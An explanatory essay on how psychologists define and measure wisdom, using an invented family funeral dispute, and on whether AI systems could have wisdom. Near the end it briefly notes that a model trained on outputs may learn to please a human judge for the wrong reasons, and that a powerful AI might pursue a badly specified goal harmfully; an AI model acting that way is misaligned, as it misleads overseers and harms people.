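# How psychologists define wisdom and whether AI can have it

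## How psychologists define wisdom

In everyday use, wisdom means sound judgment about hard matters in life, such as whether to leave a marriage, how to advise a friend in trouble, or how to settle a quarrel where nobody is simply right. Philosophers have discussed it since antiquity, but psychologists began studying it seriously only in the late 1970s and early 1980s, according to Glück and Weststrate's *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant* (2022). Several started by asking people outside academia what a wise person is like. Psychologists have since written formal definitions of wisdom and developed tests based on those definitions.

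Some researchers now apply these definitions to language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text that reply to prompts with text. In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2026) argue that these models are especially weak in one kind of metacognition. Metacognition means monitoring and steering one's own thinking, such as noticing when one doesn't know enough to decide. How much this weakness matters depends on what wisdom is, which psychologists have defined in several ways.

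Psychologists distinguish wisdom from intelligence partly because the two involve different kinds of problems. Questions on an intelligence test have right answers. According to Judith Glück in a 2026 symposium by Sternberg, Glück and Ferrari, problems that call for wisdom usually involve conflict between people with different values and goals, often stir up strong feelings, and have no single best solution that can be derived by logic.

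Clever people also do foolish things. In *Teaching for wisdom*, Sternberg, Reznitskaya and Jarvin (2007) use the managers of Enron, the American energy company that hid its losses in shell companies, as their example. They list six fallacies they think smart people are prone to: unrealistic optimism, egocentrism, believing that one knows everything, believing that one can do anything, believing that one cannot be caught, and regarding ethics as something for other people. They add that IQ scores rose by about nine points per generation in more than a dozen countries without making the world more harmonious. That is a weak argument, since wars and massacres have many causes besides the foolishness of individuals, but the Enron example is enough to support their point. Glück and Weststrate think a person probably needs a certain amount of intelligence to be wise, but they expect any more than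 that to add little.

The definitions are easier to compare using an invented case. A woman dies without leaving instructions for her funeral. Her eldest daughter, who nursed her for two years, wants a church service and a grave in the village. Her son wants to scatter her ashes on the lake where the family spent its summers. The youngest daughter, who lives abroad and had hardly spoken to her mother since an old quarrel, wants to skip the ceremony and give the money to a hospice. The undertaker needs an answer by Friday. The three have begun shouting at each other on the phone, and they ask their aunt what to do.

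### The Berlin wisdom paradigm

Paul Baltes started the first large research programme on wisdom at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin. He and his colleagues treated wisdom as a form of expertise, which people acquire through long learning and practice. *Wisdom* (Baltes and Staudinger, 2000) defines it as "an expert knowledge system concerning the fundamental pragmatics of life". The definition covers knowledge and judgment about the meaning and conduct of life, and about how people can develop toward excellence while attending to their own well-being and everyone else's.

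Trained raters judge a person's answer to a life problem by five criteria. Applied to the aunt, they would look for something like this:

| Criterion | What it covers | In the aunt's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | Human nature, relationships, social norms, the critical events of a life | Grief revives old rivalries, and a child who did the nursing may feel that the others owe her something |
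| Procedural knowledge | Ways of giving advice, weighing goals, handling conflicts and falling back on another plan | Decide by Friday between burial and cremation; leave the memorial and the gift for later |
| Lifespan contextualism | How family, work, culture, age and historical period shape a life | The eldest mourns a mother she saw every day, the youngest a mother she last knew well at twenty |
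| Value relativism | Differences in what people and societies hold dear, and tolerance of them | A Mass, a lake and a donation can each be a way of honouring someone |
| Recognition and management of uncertainty | The limits of human thinking and the unpredictability of the future | Nobody knows what the mother wanted or how the three will feel in ten years, so choose steps that they can add to |

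The Berlin researchers set a limit on value relativism. In a passage that Glück and Weststrate quote, they say that wisdom includes an explicit concern with virtue and the common good, and they deny that it makes all values equal. So the aunt could not score well by saying that every wish is as good as any other.

However, she could score well without being fond of any of the three, and without ever having lost someone close to her. The sociologist Monika Ardelt objects to this. Glück's textbook chapter *How Can Wisdom Be Measured?* explains that Ardelt sees wisdom as a characteristic of the person, not a body of knowledge. Ardelt's model has three dimensions: a deep desire to understand life, a willingness to look at things from different perspectives, and compassionate love for others. She also distinguishes between understanding a truth intellectually and realizing it through experience.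 Someone who has only read that grief revives old rivalries has theoretical knowledge, and Ardelt believes such knowledge doesn't change the person who has it.

Baltes and Kunzmann (2004) replied that there are several legitimate ways to study wisdom. One, drawn mostly from Western philosophy, treats it as an analytic theory of expert knowledge, judgment and advice. Another, closer to Asian traditions, looks for it in wise persons and what they produce. Wise persons, they wrote, "are approximations to wisdom, but they are not wisdom", and the theory describes a utopia that no individual reaches. *The Important Difference Between Psychologists’ Labs and Real Life* (Glück, 2020) reports that they also conceded that their model described wisdom-related knowledge and not wisdom as such. The reply is a fair defence of the Berlin programme as research on knowledge, but it does not refute Ardelt's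 main point, because a person might know everything in the table and live no more wisely for it.

### Sternberg's balance theory and the tree of philosophy

Glück recalls in the 2026 symposium that Baltes insisted on leaving it to ethics to decide whether some value orientations are better than others. Robert Sternberg, who came to wisdom from research on intelligence, however, included values in his definition.

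In his balance theory of 1998, wisdom is the use of tacit knowledge, mediated by values, to achieve a common good. Tacit knowledge is what a person needs to know in order to manage in some area of life, but which nobody teaches explicitly and which people often cannot put into words. In the later version that Sternberg and colleagues give, intelligence, creativity and knowledge in general take its place. The rest of the definition says how one reaches the common good, and it involves three kinds of balancing:

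- Interests: one's own (intrapersonal), other people's (interpersonal), and those of a larger whole such as a city, a country, a religion or the environment (extrapersonal).
- Time: the short term and the long term.
- Responses: adapting to the environment as it is, shaping it, or selecting a new one, as when someone leaves a job or a marriage.

In the siblings' case, the eldest daughter's need to have her two years of nursing acknowledged is an intrapersonal interest. The relations among the three are interpersonal, and the parish, the grandchildren and the hospice are extrapersonal. The short-term concern is Friday, and the long-term concern is whether the three still visit each other in ten years. They could adapt by accepting the church service as the priest usually holds it. They could shape the service, with readings that the youngest chooses and a collection for the hospice. Or they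 could select something else, giving up on a joint ceremony and each mourning in their own way. Sternberg's theory does not prescribe any of these, but it excludes some motives. If the aunt arranges matters so that her favourite niece wins and the others lose, she is not acting wisely by its standard, however well she understands the family.

In *Balance Theory of Wisdom*, Sternberg explains that balancing interests means weighting each by its contribution to the common good, rather than giving them all equal weight. He concedes that there is no agreed definition of the common good, and adds that a large part of wisdom lies in finding one and persuading others to accept it. The theory therefore cannot settle hard cases by itself. Two aunts could weigh the same interests in good faith and still disagree, one choosing the village grave and the other the lake. Glück sees the same difficulty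 on a larger scale in the early COVID pandemic, when governments had to decide which groups to protect, how far to protect them, and who would lose out as a result.

Sternberg's 2024 "tree-of-philosophy" theory places these ideas in a wider scheme of seven branches, each named after a part of philosophy. Epistemology covers tacit knowledge, metacognitive awareness and knowing what one does not know. Ontology contains most of his earlier balance theory: the common good, the balancing of interests and the long term. Ethics involves doing the right thing despite opposition and refusing to let ends justify means. Logic requires consistency and common sense. Aesthetics concerns a deeper beauty in people and in solutions. Hermeneutics, which he describes as the study of judgment, requires people to make judgments that fit the facts and to look for knowledge they lack. Axiology, the study of value,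 requires people to measure worth by what does good for the world and to learn from other periods and cultures.

The main change from 1998 is that wise action is now part of wisdom. Sternberg lists it under ontology, as "doing the wise thing, despite the obstacles", and also calls it the trunk in which the branches meet. He includes it because he thinks many leaders said wise things in tests and university classes, then became autocrats or served only themselves once in power. Under the tree theory, an aunt who works out a fair arrangement but quietly drops the matter when the eldest daughter is furious has not been wise, even though she would have given a psychologist an excellent answer.

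### The elephant model

Glück and Weststrate think that wisdom researchers have been like the blind men in an Indian story who each touch one part of an elephant and then disagree about the animal. Some researchers have focused on knowledge and reasoning, and others on compassion and openness. Glück and Weststrate's model combines the two to describe wise behaviour in situations that are important, difficult, uncertain and emotionally challenging.

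Wise behaviour requires six qualities. Three are non-cognitive:

- an exploratory orientation, meaning a desire to understand and an open mind;
- concern for others and for a greater good;
- the ability to regulate emotions, one's own and other people's.

The other three are cognitive:

- knowledge about life and about oneself;
- metacognitive capacities, meaning awareness of uncertainty and of differing perspectives;
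- self-reflection.

To decide what belonged on the list, Glück and Weststrate looked at what laypeople and experts say about wisdom and at the available correlations. They also used thought experiments, imagining a person who knew a great deal about life but cared little for others, and a caring person who knew little about life. They thought no one would call either person wise.

The central claim is that a hard situation provokes an emotional and motivational state, which determines how much of their knowledge, metacognition and self-reflection people can use. People who are habitually curious, caring and good at managing feelings are more likely to stay open and calm, while others may become agitated or want only to win. In statistical terms, these non-cognitive qualities moderate the effect of the cognitive ones on behaviour, meaning that they change how strong that effect is. They also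 contribute directly, because wise behaviour includes listening and calming people down.

Suppose the eldest daughter is a bereavement counsellor. She has helped dozens of families through this kind of quarrel, and if a stranger described it to her, she would give an answer at least as good as her aunt's. But she shouts at her own brother on the phone. She still has the expertise that the Berlin definition requires, but under the elephant model she is not acting wisely this week, because anger and the wish to win keep her from using what she knows.

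The best argument for the model is that how wisely people reason changes from one day to the next, even though their knowledge of life does not. Experiments have also found such variation. In one by Igor Grossmann and Ethan Kross, which Glück describes, people reasoned less wisely when they imagined their own partner cheating than when they imagined someone else's doing so. Glück expects that they would do worse still if it really happened. These findings fit the model but do not quite test it, because they concern reasoning about imagined problems and the model is about behaviour in real ones. On the cognitive side, Glück and Weststrate acknowledge that no study had tested whether life knowledge is related to wisdom, though nearly everyone in the field assumes it is.

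They also argue that behaviour can be wise even when it fails, just as it can be aggressive without harming anyone. If the aunt listens to all three, keeps her temper and suggests a workable compromise, she has acted wisely even if they fall out for good. Laypeople seem less willing to call failed behaviour wise, since the stories they tell about their own wise moments nearly always end well.

### Perspectival metacognition and the common wisdom model

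Grossmann, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo in Canada, builds on the Berlin research but shifts the focus from what people know to how they handle it. He calls this perspectival metacognition, the part of metacognition that manages and integrates several perspectives on a situation, including one's own. Checking a sum or doubting one's memory is also metacognition, but there the thinker is looking for a correct answer. The siblings' quarrel may not have one, so the task is to see the situation as clearly as possible by comparing how different people see it.

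Johnson, Grossmann and colleagues name four skills. If the eldest daughter had them, she might ask herself what she really knows about her mother's wishes, and remember that the talk of a church funeral dates from before the illness (intellectual humility). She might notice that what suited her father's funeral may not suit this one, because the youngest was still at home then (context sensitivity). She might also weigh her brother's and sister's claims against her own (balancing of interests) and look for an arrangement that makes sense from all three positions (integration of perspectives).

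These skills became the core of a model that other researchers also endorsed. In July 2019 a group of them met in Toronto to clear up confusion about what wisdom is and how to assess it. Grossmann, Weststrate, Ardelt and colleagues (2020) drew on a survey of scientists in the field and concluded, in *The Science of Wisdom in a Polarized World*, that empirical approaches converge on "the morally-grounded application of metacognition to reasoning and problem-solving". They called this the common wisdom model. The moral grounding consists of aims, which the University of Waterloo summarizes as shared humanity, the common good and the pursuit of truth. Because of these aims, the model would not count the brother as wise if he skillfully took his sisters' perspectives to find out which of them would give in first.

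Critics found the moral part of the model vague. It lists balancing one's own interests with those of others as both a metacognitive skill and a moral aim, so it is unclear whether this is something a wise person can do or wants to do. Grossmann, Weststrate and colleagues (2020) responded in *A common model is essential for a cumulative science of wisdom* by clarifying what morality means in the model and how it relates to metacognition. Johnson and colleagues have since suggested that when people deal with each other repeatedly, as siblings do, or have a reputation to lose, putting the common good first may be the most effective course even for the selfish. This would explain why wise people look after others, but someone who does so only out of self-interest is not what Sternberg or Ardelt means by a wise person.

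Glück objects that the model leaves out emotion. She says she is good at considering perspectives and knowing the limits of her knowledge, but still yells and slams doors, or would like to, in some family conflicts and useless meetings. She proposes describing the model as one of wise reasoning. She also suspects that a survey of experts was bound to produce a model without emotion, since it keeps only what nearly all of them accept. An earlier survey supports her to some extent. When 30 wisdom experts rated how important characteristics were to wisdom on a scale from 1 to 9, empathy averaged 8.3 and emotional regulation 8.0. Recognizing the limits of one's knowledge rated highest, at 8.8. Grossmann has moved some way toward her view. In an encyclopedia entry, *Wisdom* (2024), he writes that wise individuals regulate their emotions and that emotional competencies complement metacognitive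 ones, but he leaves open whether empathy is part of wisdom or distinct from it.

### Ferrari's alternative: wisdom as an appraisal

Michel Ferrari, the third participant in the 2026 symposium, doubts that wisdom should be defined by a list of components. He sees wisdom as an appraisal. Calling a person, an action or an experience wise marks it as worthy of admiration and aspiration, and people learn what the word means from examples such as Socrates or the Buddha. These appraisals depend on values, which change over time. For example, when Odysseus comes home, he kills his wife's suitors and then the servants who had slept with them. Ferrari considers the killing of the servants unwise, but supposes that many ancient Greeks did not.

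In one study, Ferrari asked older people to recall a moment when they had been wise. A 90-year-old man answered that he had slipped while boarding a bus and broken his hip. He explained that the fall was a misfortune, but it changed his life in an instant, and it seemed wise to him to realize that every moment has that potential. Ferrari thought this was the wisest thing anyone said in the study. He does not see how one could measure its wisdom, which he thinks lies in the change it produced in the listener.

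On this view, whether the aunt was wise depends on who is judging her. The parish may admire her for saving the funeral Mass, while the youngest daughter's friends think she gave in to convention. Ferrari still thinks that better-informed people can recognize an appraisal as mistaken, and that some qualities, including those in Glück's and Sternberg's models, belong to wisdom in every context. His view is therefore closer to the others than his starting point suggests. He mainly disputes the idea that a researcher can fix the components of wisdom in advance without already having decided what kind of life deserves admiration.

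### Where the definitions agree and part

All five definitions, counting Sternberg's two theories separately, require a wise person to consider several points of view and to fit the response to the circumstances. All except Sternberg's balance theory also explicitly include awareness of the limits of one's own knowledge, which he added in his tree theory. The definitions differ on whether motive, emotion and action are parts of wisdom or only accompany it.

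| Definition | Motive | Emotion | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin paradigm | The common good belongs to what the expert knows; the expert's own motives do not count | Not a criterion | Not a criterion |
| Balance theory | Essential: wisdom aims at a common good | Not in the definition | A balanced choice of response |
| Tree of philosophy | Essential | Useful, but no guarantee of wisdom | Essential |
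| Elephant model | One of the six qualities | One of the six qualities | What the model explains |
| Common wisdom model | Moral aims ground the reasoning | Not a separate component | Reasoning comes first |

Little disagreement remains about motive. Even the Berlin group included the common good in its account of wisdom, and the three participants in the symposium all agree that wisdom is oriented toward it. The remaining question is whether a wise person must want the common good or need only know how to reason about it.

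Glück and Sternberg disagree more sharply about emotion. Glück thinks that people who can't regulate their emotions can't use their good sense just when they need it. Sternberg grants that emotion regulation is useful, and at a stretch perhaps necessary, but says a perfectly calm person may do nothing to help anyone. Both can be right, since emotion regulation could be necessary for wisdom without being sufficient.

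Action is the hardest of the three to settle, because what counts as evidence of wisdom depends on whether wisdom includes it. If wisdom is knowledge or reasoning, the aunt shows it by giving a good answer, which a psychologist can record. If wisdom includes acting, as Sternberg now holds, her answer is at best a prediction of what she would do, and the psychologist would have to see how she acts when the eldest daughter starts to shout.

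## How wisdom is measured in people

Psychologists have mostly studied wisdom through what people say. Some give people a difficult problem and have trained raters score their answers. Others use questionnaires in which people rate themselves.

### Thinking aloud about a stranger's problem

In the best-known problem from the Berlin programme, a 15-year-old girl wants to get married right away. After some practice tasks, an interviewer reads out the problem, asks what one should consider and do, and records the participant thinking aloud.

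Baltes and Staudinger give examples of a poor answer and a good one. The low-scoring speaker says that marrying at 15 is simply wrong, that supporting the idea would be irresponsible, and that somebody has to tell the girl so. The high-scoring speaker also thinks such marriages are usually bad, but considers exceptions: the girl might be terminally ill, have just lost her parents, or live in a culture or period with different values. This speaker also thinks about how to talk to her, given the emotional state she may be in.

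Glück, König and colleagues (2013) describe the scoring in detail in *How to measure wisdom*. They used another Berlin problem, about people who look back on their lives and realize they have not achieved what they once wanted. Ten trained students, two for each of the five criteria, rated the transcripts on a scale from 1 (very little correspondence to an ideal response) to 7 (very strong correspondence). On the uncertainty criterion, for example, a speaker does well by admitting, after a long answer, that they don't really know how any of this would work out in a real situation.

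The two raters of each criterion did not always agree. The correlation between their scores ranged from 0.47 for lifespan contextualism to 0.72 for procedural knowledge. A correlation of 0 means no relation, 1 means a perfect match, and a negative value means that one score tends to fall as the other rises. Earlier studies found better agreement, perhaps because their raters were middle-aged academics instead of students.

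The method is expensive, and Glück's group had already tried written answers and fewer raters without success. Its advantage is that participants don't know the criteria, or even that the test is about wisdom. Telling them might not help much, since an instruction to answer wisely made some people do worse in an earlier experiment by Glück and Baltes.

### Advice letters and newspaper reports

Grossmann's wise reasoning tasks also use open answers, but they all concern conflicts. Grossmann, Karasawa, Izumi and colleagues (2012), in *Aging and Wisdom*, had participants read newspaper articles about clashes between groups, such as a dispute on a poor Pacific island over whether to let in foreign oil companies. In a second session they read real letters to an advice columnist about trouble between siblings, friends or spouses. After each story the interviewer asked what would happen next, and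 why. Coders who did not know the participants' ages then scored each answer from 1 (not at all) to 3 (a great deal) on six aspects:

- considering the perspectives of the people involved;
- recognizing that things may change;
- recognizing that the conflict could unfold in several ways;
- acknowledging uncertainty and the limits of one's own knowledge;
- searching for a compromise;
- predicting that the conflict will be resolved.

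The last of these is questionable as a sign of wisdom, because some conflicts never end and a wise person might see that.

*The Strengths of Wisdom Provide Unique Contributions to Improved Leadership* (Grossmann and Brienza, 2018) discusses one such letter. A woman complains that around election time her husband shows political news clips to visiting friends, who are too polite to object. She has asked him to stop, but he refuses. A wise reasoner might consider that she doesn't fully know his motives, that the habit may pass, and that the friends have views of their own. An intelligent but self-centred reasoner might instead list every time he has done it, which would probably make the quarrel worse.

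Older Americans do well on these tasks. For *Reasoning about social conflicts improves into old age* (2010), Grossmann and colleagues recruited 247 people in Michigan in three age groups, according to the Press Herald. One story was about Kyrgyz migrants in Tajikistan who wanted to keep their customs while the Tajiks wanted them to assimilate. HealthDay (2010) reports that people aged 60 and over scored higher than both younger groups. People who gave wise answers expected something of both sides. One person, whose answer was unwise, said that people who couldn't speak the language should stay at home.

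The pattern did not hold in Japan. The 2012 study compared 225 Americans with 186 Japanese. Among the Americans, age correlated with wise reasoning at 0.53 for conflicts between groups and 0.24 for personal ones. Among the Japanese, both correlations were close to zero. Younger Japanese scored higher than younger Americans. Grossmann and colleagues had expected this because Japanese children learn early to keep the peace, while Americans continue to practice settling disputes as they age. But the study compared people of different ages at one time, so it cannot rule out differences between generations.

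It also revealed two problems with the measure. People who spoke longer scored higher, with correlations of up to 0.41 for single aspects, so the researchers had to remove the effect of length statistically. A person's scores on different stories also correlated at only 0.15 to 0.18 on average, so someone who reasoned wisely about the oil dispute was only slightly more likely than others to reason wisely about the next conflict.

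*Looking Beyond Linear* (Glück, Weststrate and Scherpf, 2022) lists the well-being results of an earlier study by Grossmann's group. Wise reasoning correlated with life satisfaction at 0.17, with negative feelings at −0.27 and with depressive brooding at −0.33, but not with positive feelings. These correlations are modest, and they don't show whether reasoning wisely makes people feel better or feeling better helps them reason wisely.

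### Questionnaires

A questionnaire needs no interviewer or raters. On Ardelt's 39-item Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale, people rate how much they agree with statements such as "I always try to look at all sides of a problem." Jeffrey Webster's 40-item Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale covers openness, emotional regulation, life experience, reflection on the past and, unusually, humour. The Adult Self-Transcendence Inventory, by Michael Levenson and colleagues, contains statements about inner peace and feeling part of a greater whole.

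Self-ratings of wisdom can mislead because wise people are supposed to know their own faults, so they may rate themselves lower than fools do. To reduce boasting, Ardelt includes many statements that a wise person should reject, such as that things often go wrong through no fault of one's own. But Glück and colleagues point out that someone might reject this statement because they think nothing ever goes wrong for them.

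Self-ratings also make wisdom look more closely tied to happiness. Glück, Weststrate and Scherpf gave 155 Austrians two questionnaires and two interview-based measures of wisdom. Most of the correlations between well-being and the questionnaires were significant, while most of those with the interviews were not. This may be partly because people with a rosy view of themselves give high ratings on any flattering scale. The scatterplots showed a pattern that the correlations missed, in which people who scored high on wisdom tended to be high in well-being, but plenty of happy people scored low on wisdom.

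In *Wisdom, Bias, and Balance*, Brienza, Kung and colleagues tried to make self-report more concrete with their Situated Wise Reasoning Scale, which they tested with 4,463 people. Participants recall a specific conflict from their own lives, then use a five-point scale to rate 21 statements about how they approached it. The statements cover considering the other person's perspective, recognizing that the situation could change and turn out in different ways, showing intellectual humility, looking for a compromise, and seeing the event as an outside observer would.

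Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Awe and Wise Reasoning*, summarize how well the scale performed in that research:

| Statistic | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Cronbach's alpha | Above 0.90 | People who rate themselves high on one statement tend to do so on the others |
| Correlation with a retest two years later | 0.48 | People keep their relative positions only in part |
| Correlations with other wisdom measures | 0.19 to 0.39 | The scale overlaps a little with other tests |

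The alpha is less impressive than it looks, because alpha rises with the number of statements. For *k* statements with an average correlation of *r*, it is roughly *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), so 21 statements need an average correlation of only 0.30 to reach 0.90. A high alpha also doesn't show that the statements measure wisdom, since 21 statements about vanity could correlate with each other just as strongly.

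Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one set of scores that the other can account for. Scores on the first test account for about 23 percent of the variation in scores on the second. Ardelt's scale had a much higher retest correlation, 0.85, though over ten months instead of two years. We would expect scores to change somewhat when people describe a different conflict each time, but part of the change may be measurement error. The correlations with other measures correspond to an overlap of 4 to 15 percent.

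### How far the measures agree

The 2013 study by Glück and colleagues put the Berlin task and the three general questionnaires side by side. Through newspapers and radio in the Austrian province of Carinthia, the researchers asked the public to nominate wise people, and excluded anyone who nominated themselves. They tested 47 nominees and 123 other people, but to save money they scored the Berlin task only for the nominees and 47 controls of similar age and gender. The measures correlated as follows:

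| | Webster's scale | Self-transcendence | Ardelt's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin task | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Webster's scale | | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Self-transcendence | | | 0.58 |

All of these correlations are statistically significant, but most are low for tests that supposedly measure the same quality. Scores on two standard intelligence tests usually correlate far more strongly. Random error within the tests explains only a little of this. A standard correction for that error, which divides each correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' alphas, raises the Berlin figures to between 0.26 and 0.36. The correction may be too small, because each person answered just one Berlin problem and might have done better or worse on another. The sample may also have lowered the correlations, because only about a tenth of those invited as controls took part, and they were probably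 more reflective than most people.

Even so, a study's findings can depend on which test it uses. In this sample, older people scored slightly lower on Ardelt's scale (−0.17) and, if anything, slightly higher on Webster's (0.15). People who scored higher on Webster's scale also tended to be more empathetic (a correlation of 0.39), but scores on the Berlin task had almost no correlation with empathy (−0.01).

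Glück and colleagues suggest that the tests measure different kinds of wisdom: insight into one's own life, concern for others, and good thinking about life in general. This fits the tests' definitions of wisdom, since the Berlin criteria leave out compassion and Ardelt's model requires it. But the tests would also correlate weakly if one of them did not measure wisdom at all, and the researchers found none of them entirely convincing.

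### Solomon's paradox

People tend to reason more wisely about other people's problems than about their own. In *Exploring Solomon's Paradox*, Grossmann and Kross (2014) named this tendency after King Solomon, who gave famously good advice but managed his own affairs badly. Their first experiment, the one Glück describes, involved 104 University of Michigan students who were in relationships. A computer randomly assigned each student to imagine either that their partner had slept with a close friend, or that the same thing had happened to their best friend. The students then rated how important it was to know more about the circumstances and to look for a compromise, and how much they had considered the other people's perspectives. They also described how things might turn out, and judges counted the different outcomes.

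Students who thought about their friend's relationship scored about one standard deviation higher than those who thought about their own. Because the stories were assigned at random, the gap is unlikely to come from differences in character or knowledge. One might object to the question about compromise, because refusing to compromise with an unfaithful partner is not necessarily foolish.

In a second experiment, with 120 students, the gap disappeared when people thought about their own case in the third person, using their names instead of "I". In a third experiment, with 469 adults and a story about betrayal by a friend or relative, people aged 60 to 80 were just as prone to the bias as people aged 20 to 40. Older Americans' advantage on the newspaper stories may therefore be limited to strangers' conflicts.

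The paradox is probably real, but later studies found a smaller effect than the first experiment did. *Do bystanders always see more than the players?* (Lin, Zheng and Wang, 2023) combined 20 samples from six studies and found an average difference of 0.32 standard deviations, which means that about 62 percent of people reasoning about someone else would score above the average for people reasoning about themselves. The difference was 0.61 with questions like those of Grossmann and Kross, but only 0.23 with the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale. Smaller samples also showed larger effects, which can happen when journals publish mainly striking results, and Lin and colleagues did not test for that.

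A person's wisdom seems to vary from one problem to another. Grossmann and Brienza report that it also varies from day to day, at least as much as average levels differ between people. A single test is therefore a poor basis for calling somebody wise or unwise.

### Wise words and wise action

All of these instruments record words or ratings. In the symposium by Sternberg and colleagues, Sternberg objects that "the measure of wisdom is in the action" and doubts that people will do under adversity what they say on a test. He trusts self-ratings so little that he thinks a low score could just as well be a sign of wisdom.

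The Austrian data offer a partial check. The participants also gave interviews about a serious conflict in their own lives, and a separate group of students rated these interviews for wisdom. The ratings correlated with the Berlin scores at only 0.22. People nominated as wise averaged 3.17 on the seven-point Berlin scale, against 2.62 for the controls, but the difference was no longer clearly significant after the researchers adjusted for education and vocabulary. Neither comparison uses direct observations of behavior, and some nominators barely knew their nominees. Still, the results give some support to Sternberg's doubts.

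Glück largely agrees with him about the goal. She says an ideally valid measure would assess how people behave in the challenging situations where wisdom shows most clearly. Researchers can't ethically create some of these situations, such as a family quarrel, so she favours asking about real events, as in the interviews and the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale. These methods still depend on what people notice about themselves and are willing to admit. She hopes that new technology, including AI, will soon let researchers create virtual situations and watch what people do in them, although participants would know that no real relationship was at stake.

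## What the definitions require of a machine

Psychologists wrote their definitions of wisdom with people in mind. The psychiatrist Dilip Jeste made an early attempt to apply one to machines in *Beyond artificial intelligence* (Jeste, Graham and colleagues, 2020), which proposed three principles for "artificial wisdom". A wise system would learn from its mistakes and consider several perspectives. It would treat people with compassion and advise them. It would also recognize their emotions and help them regulate those emotions and make good decisions.

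Jeste and colleagues did not think such a system would really be wise. In their view, wisdom depends on consciousness, autonomy, will and the ability to attribute thoughts to others, and only humans have these. They thought a computer could at most perform wise acts. They present this view as generally agreed and do not argue for it.

They also suggested a test modelled on Alan Turing's. An evaluator discusses moral dilemmas by text with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the evaluator can't reliably tell which is which. This is a poor test of wisdom, because a machine could pass by resembling an average person and fail by giving noticeably better advice.

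### Problems that calculation cannot solve

Johnson and colleagues, a group of eleven psychologists and computer scientists, start from what wisdom does for people. They argue that it helps with intractable problems, meaning problems that do not yield to analytic techniques such as optimization. They name seven kinds, and the siblings' quarrel over the funeral has something of each:

| Kind of problem | What defeats calculation | In the siblings' case |
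|---|---|---|
| Incommensurable | The values at stake have no common scale | Nobody can measure a Mass, a lake and a gift to a hospice in the same unit |
| Transformative | The outcome may change what people want | If the funeral reconciles the youngest with the family, she may come to want a grave to visit |
| Radically uncertain | Nobody can list the possible outcomes | The family may change over ten years in ways that none of them can imagine |
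| Chaotic | Small differences at the start have large effects | One remark on the phone may decide whether two of them ever speak again |
| Nonstationary | The underlying process changes over time | The mother used to keep the peace, so past quarrels are a poor guide to this one |
| Out of distribution | The situation lies far outside experience | The aunt has never met anyone who wanted no ceremony at all |
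| Computationally explosive | Finding the best answer would take impossible resources | Seventy relatives can sit down to the funeral meal in about 10¹⁰⁰ different orders |

People handle such problems with object-level strategies, which propose a solution to the problem itself. Some are rules of thumb, such as "put family relationships first". Others are narratives, as when the aunt imagines how each plan would play out, drawing on quarrels she has seen. Still others are formal procedures, as when doctors calculate risk scores.

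The trouble is that people have many of these strategies, and they conflict. "Look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" are both good advice on some occasions. Wisdom therefore also requires metacognitive strategies for managing the object-level ones. Johnson and colleagues list six. Intellectual humility, context adaptability and viewpoint balancing are familiar from Grossmann's account of perspectival metacognition. The other three are:

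- epistemic deference: being willing to defer to someone else's expertise;
- scenario flexibility: considering the different ways in which a situation could unfold;
- perspective seeking: drawing on several points of view.

The six strategies are ways to find the information that an object-level strategy needs, choose between strategies that conflict, and check whether the result makes sense. For example, if the aunt usually recommends a compromise, she should question that advice when she sees that one sibling is exploiting the other two.

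### The cardiologist and the junior colleague

One example from Johnson and colleagues is Daphne, a world-class cardiologist who consults a junior colleague because he knows more about a patient's history. She has to choose between two sensible rules, "trust your judgment" and "trust knowledgeable experts". The table compares her steps with those a hospital's diagnostic AI might take in her place.

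| Strategy | The cardiologist | A diagnostic AI |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual humility | She realizes that she doesn't understand the symptoms | It reports that no diagnosis fits well, instead of naming the most common one |
| Perspective seeking | She asks her colleague | It requests the patient's history from the doctor who took it |
| Context adaptability | She considers whether something unusual about this patient limits what his expertise can tell her | It checks whether his observations still apply now that the patient takes a new drug |
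| Epistemic deference | She adopts his view | It ranks his explanation above its own first choice |

The last step means little without the others. An AI that gave way whenever anyone contradicted it would also adopt the junior doctor's view, but it would do so even when he was wrong. A single correct diagnosis therefore can't show whether the AI deferred to his judgment or merely complied.

Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that language models have rudimentary metacognition. Models can sort math problems by solution method and, on easier problems, judge whether a step led in the right direction. But they often invent an answer when they should admit ignorance, and they misjudge their own abilities and the strength of their evidence. A model with these faults may fail at the cardiologist's first step, which would leave it no reason to take the second.

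### Why wiser AI might work better

Johnson and colleagues expect four benefits from better metacognition. The first is robustness. A system can fail by giving very different answers to similar questions, by erring consistently in one direction, or by doing badly in new situations. A wise AI would check whether it had good reason to treat similar cases differently, look for gaps in its training data, and lower its confidence in unfamiliar situations.

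They also expect wise AI to be easier to understand, but this depends on whether people can observe their own reasoning, which is unsettled. One view is that people observe some of it and can report it. Another, which co-author Nick Chater has defended in a book, is that the mind is "flat", meaning that people see only the results of their thinking and infer plausible reasons afterwards. Better metacognition should make machines' explanations more accurate if they work the first way, but it can only produce more useful stories if they work the second way. A more convincing story could even be a disadvantage for someone inspecting an AI for faults.

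Cooperation requires partners to understand each other, communicate honestly and make credible promises. People keep promises partly because breaking them brings punishment, a bad reputation, shame or guilt. An AI may not feel shame or guilt, and it may overestimate what its human partners can do. Wise metacognition would help it find out what its partners know and decide which of their statements to trust. It is less clear how metacognition would make the AI's own promises credible.

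The fourth benefit is safety. Johnson and colleagues think the main danger for now is ordinary incompetence, such as bad tax advice or a clumsy surgical robot, and a system that recognized when it was likely to fail could ask for help. They also discuss the fear that a very powerful AI might pursue a badly specified goal in ways that harm everyone. They think wisdom would help here too, because people use common sense to fill in what an instruction leaves out.

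All four predictions are based on an analogy with people. The case is strongest for ordinary mistakes, because a system that can detect when it is likely to be wrong gives its users a chance to step in.

### How to build it

In the University of Waterloo's *How to make wise AI systems*, Grossmann says wisdom had seemed too philosophical and too human-centred to formalize for machines. He thinks breaking it into specific strategies gives a concrete plan for building it.

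Developers usually train models on their outputs and not on the reasoning behind them, so a model can learn to please a human judge for the wrong reasons. It might copy a wise person's decisions without any of that person's metacognition.

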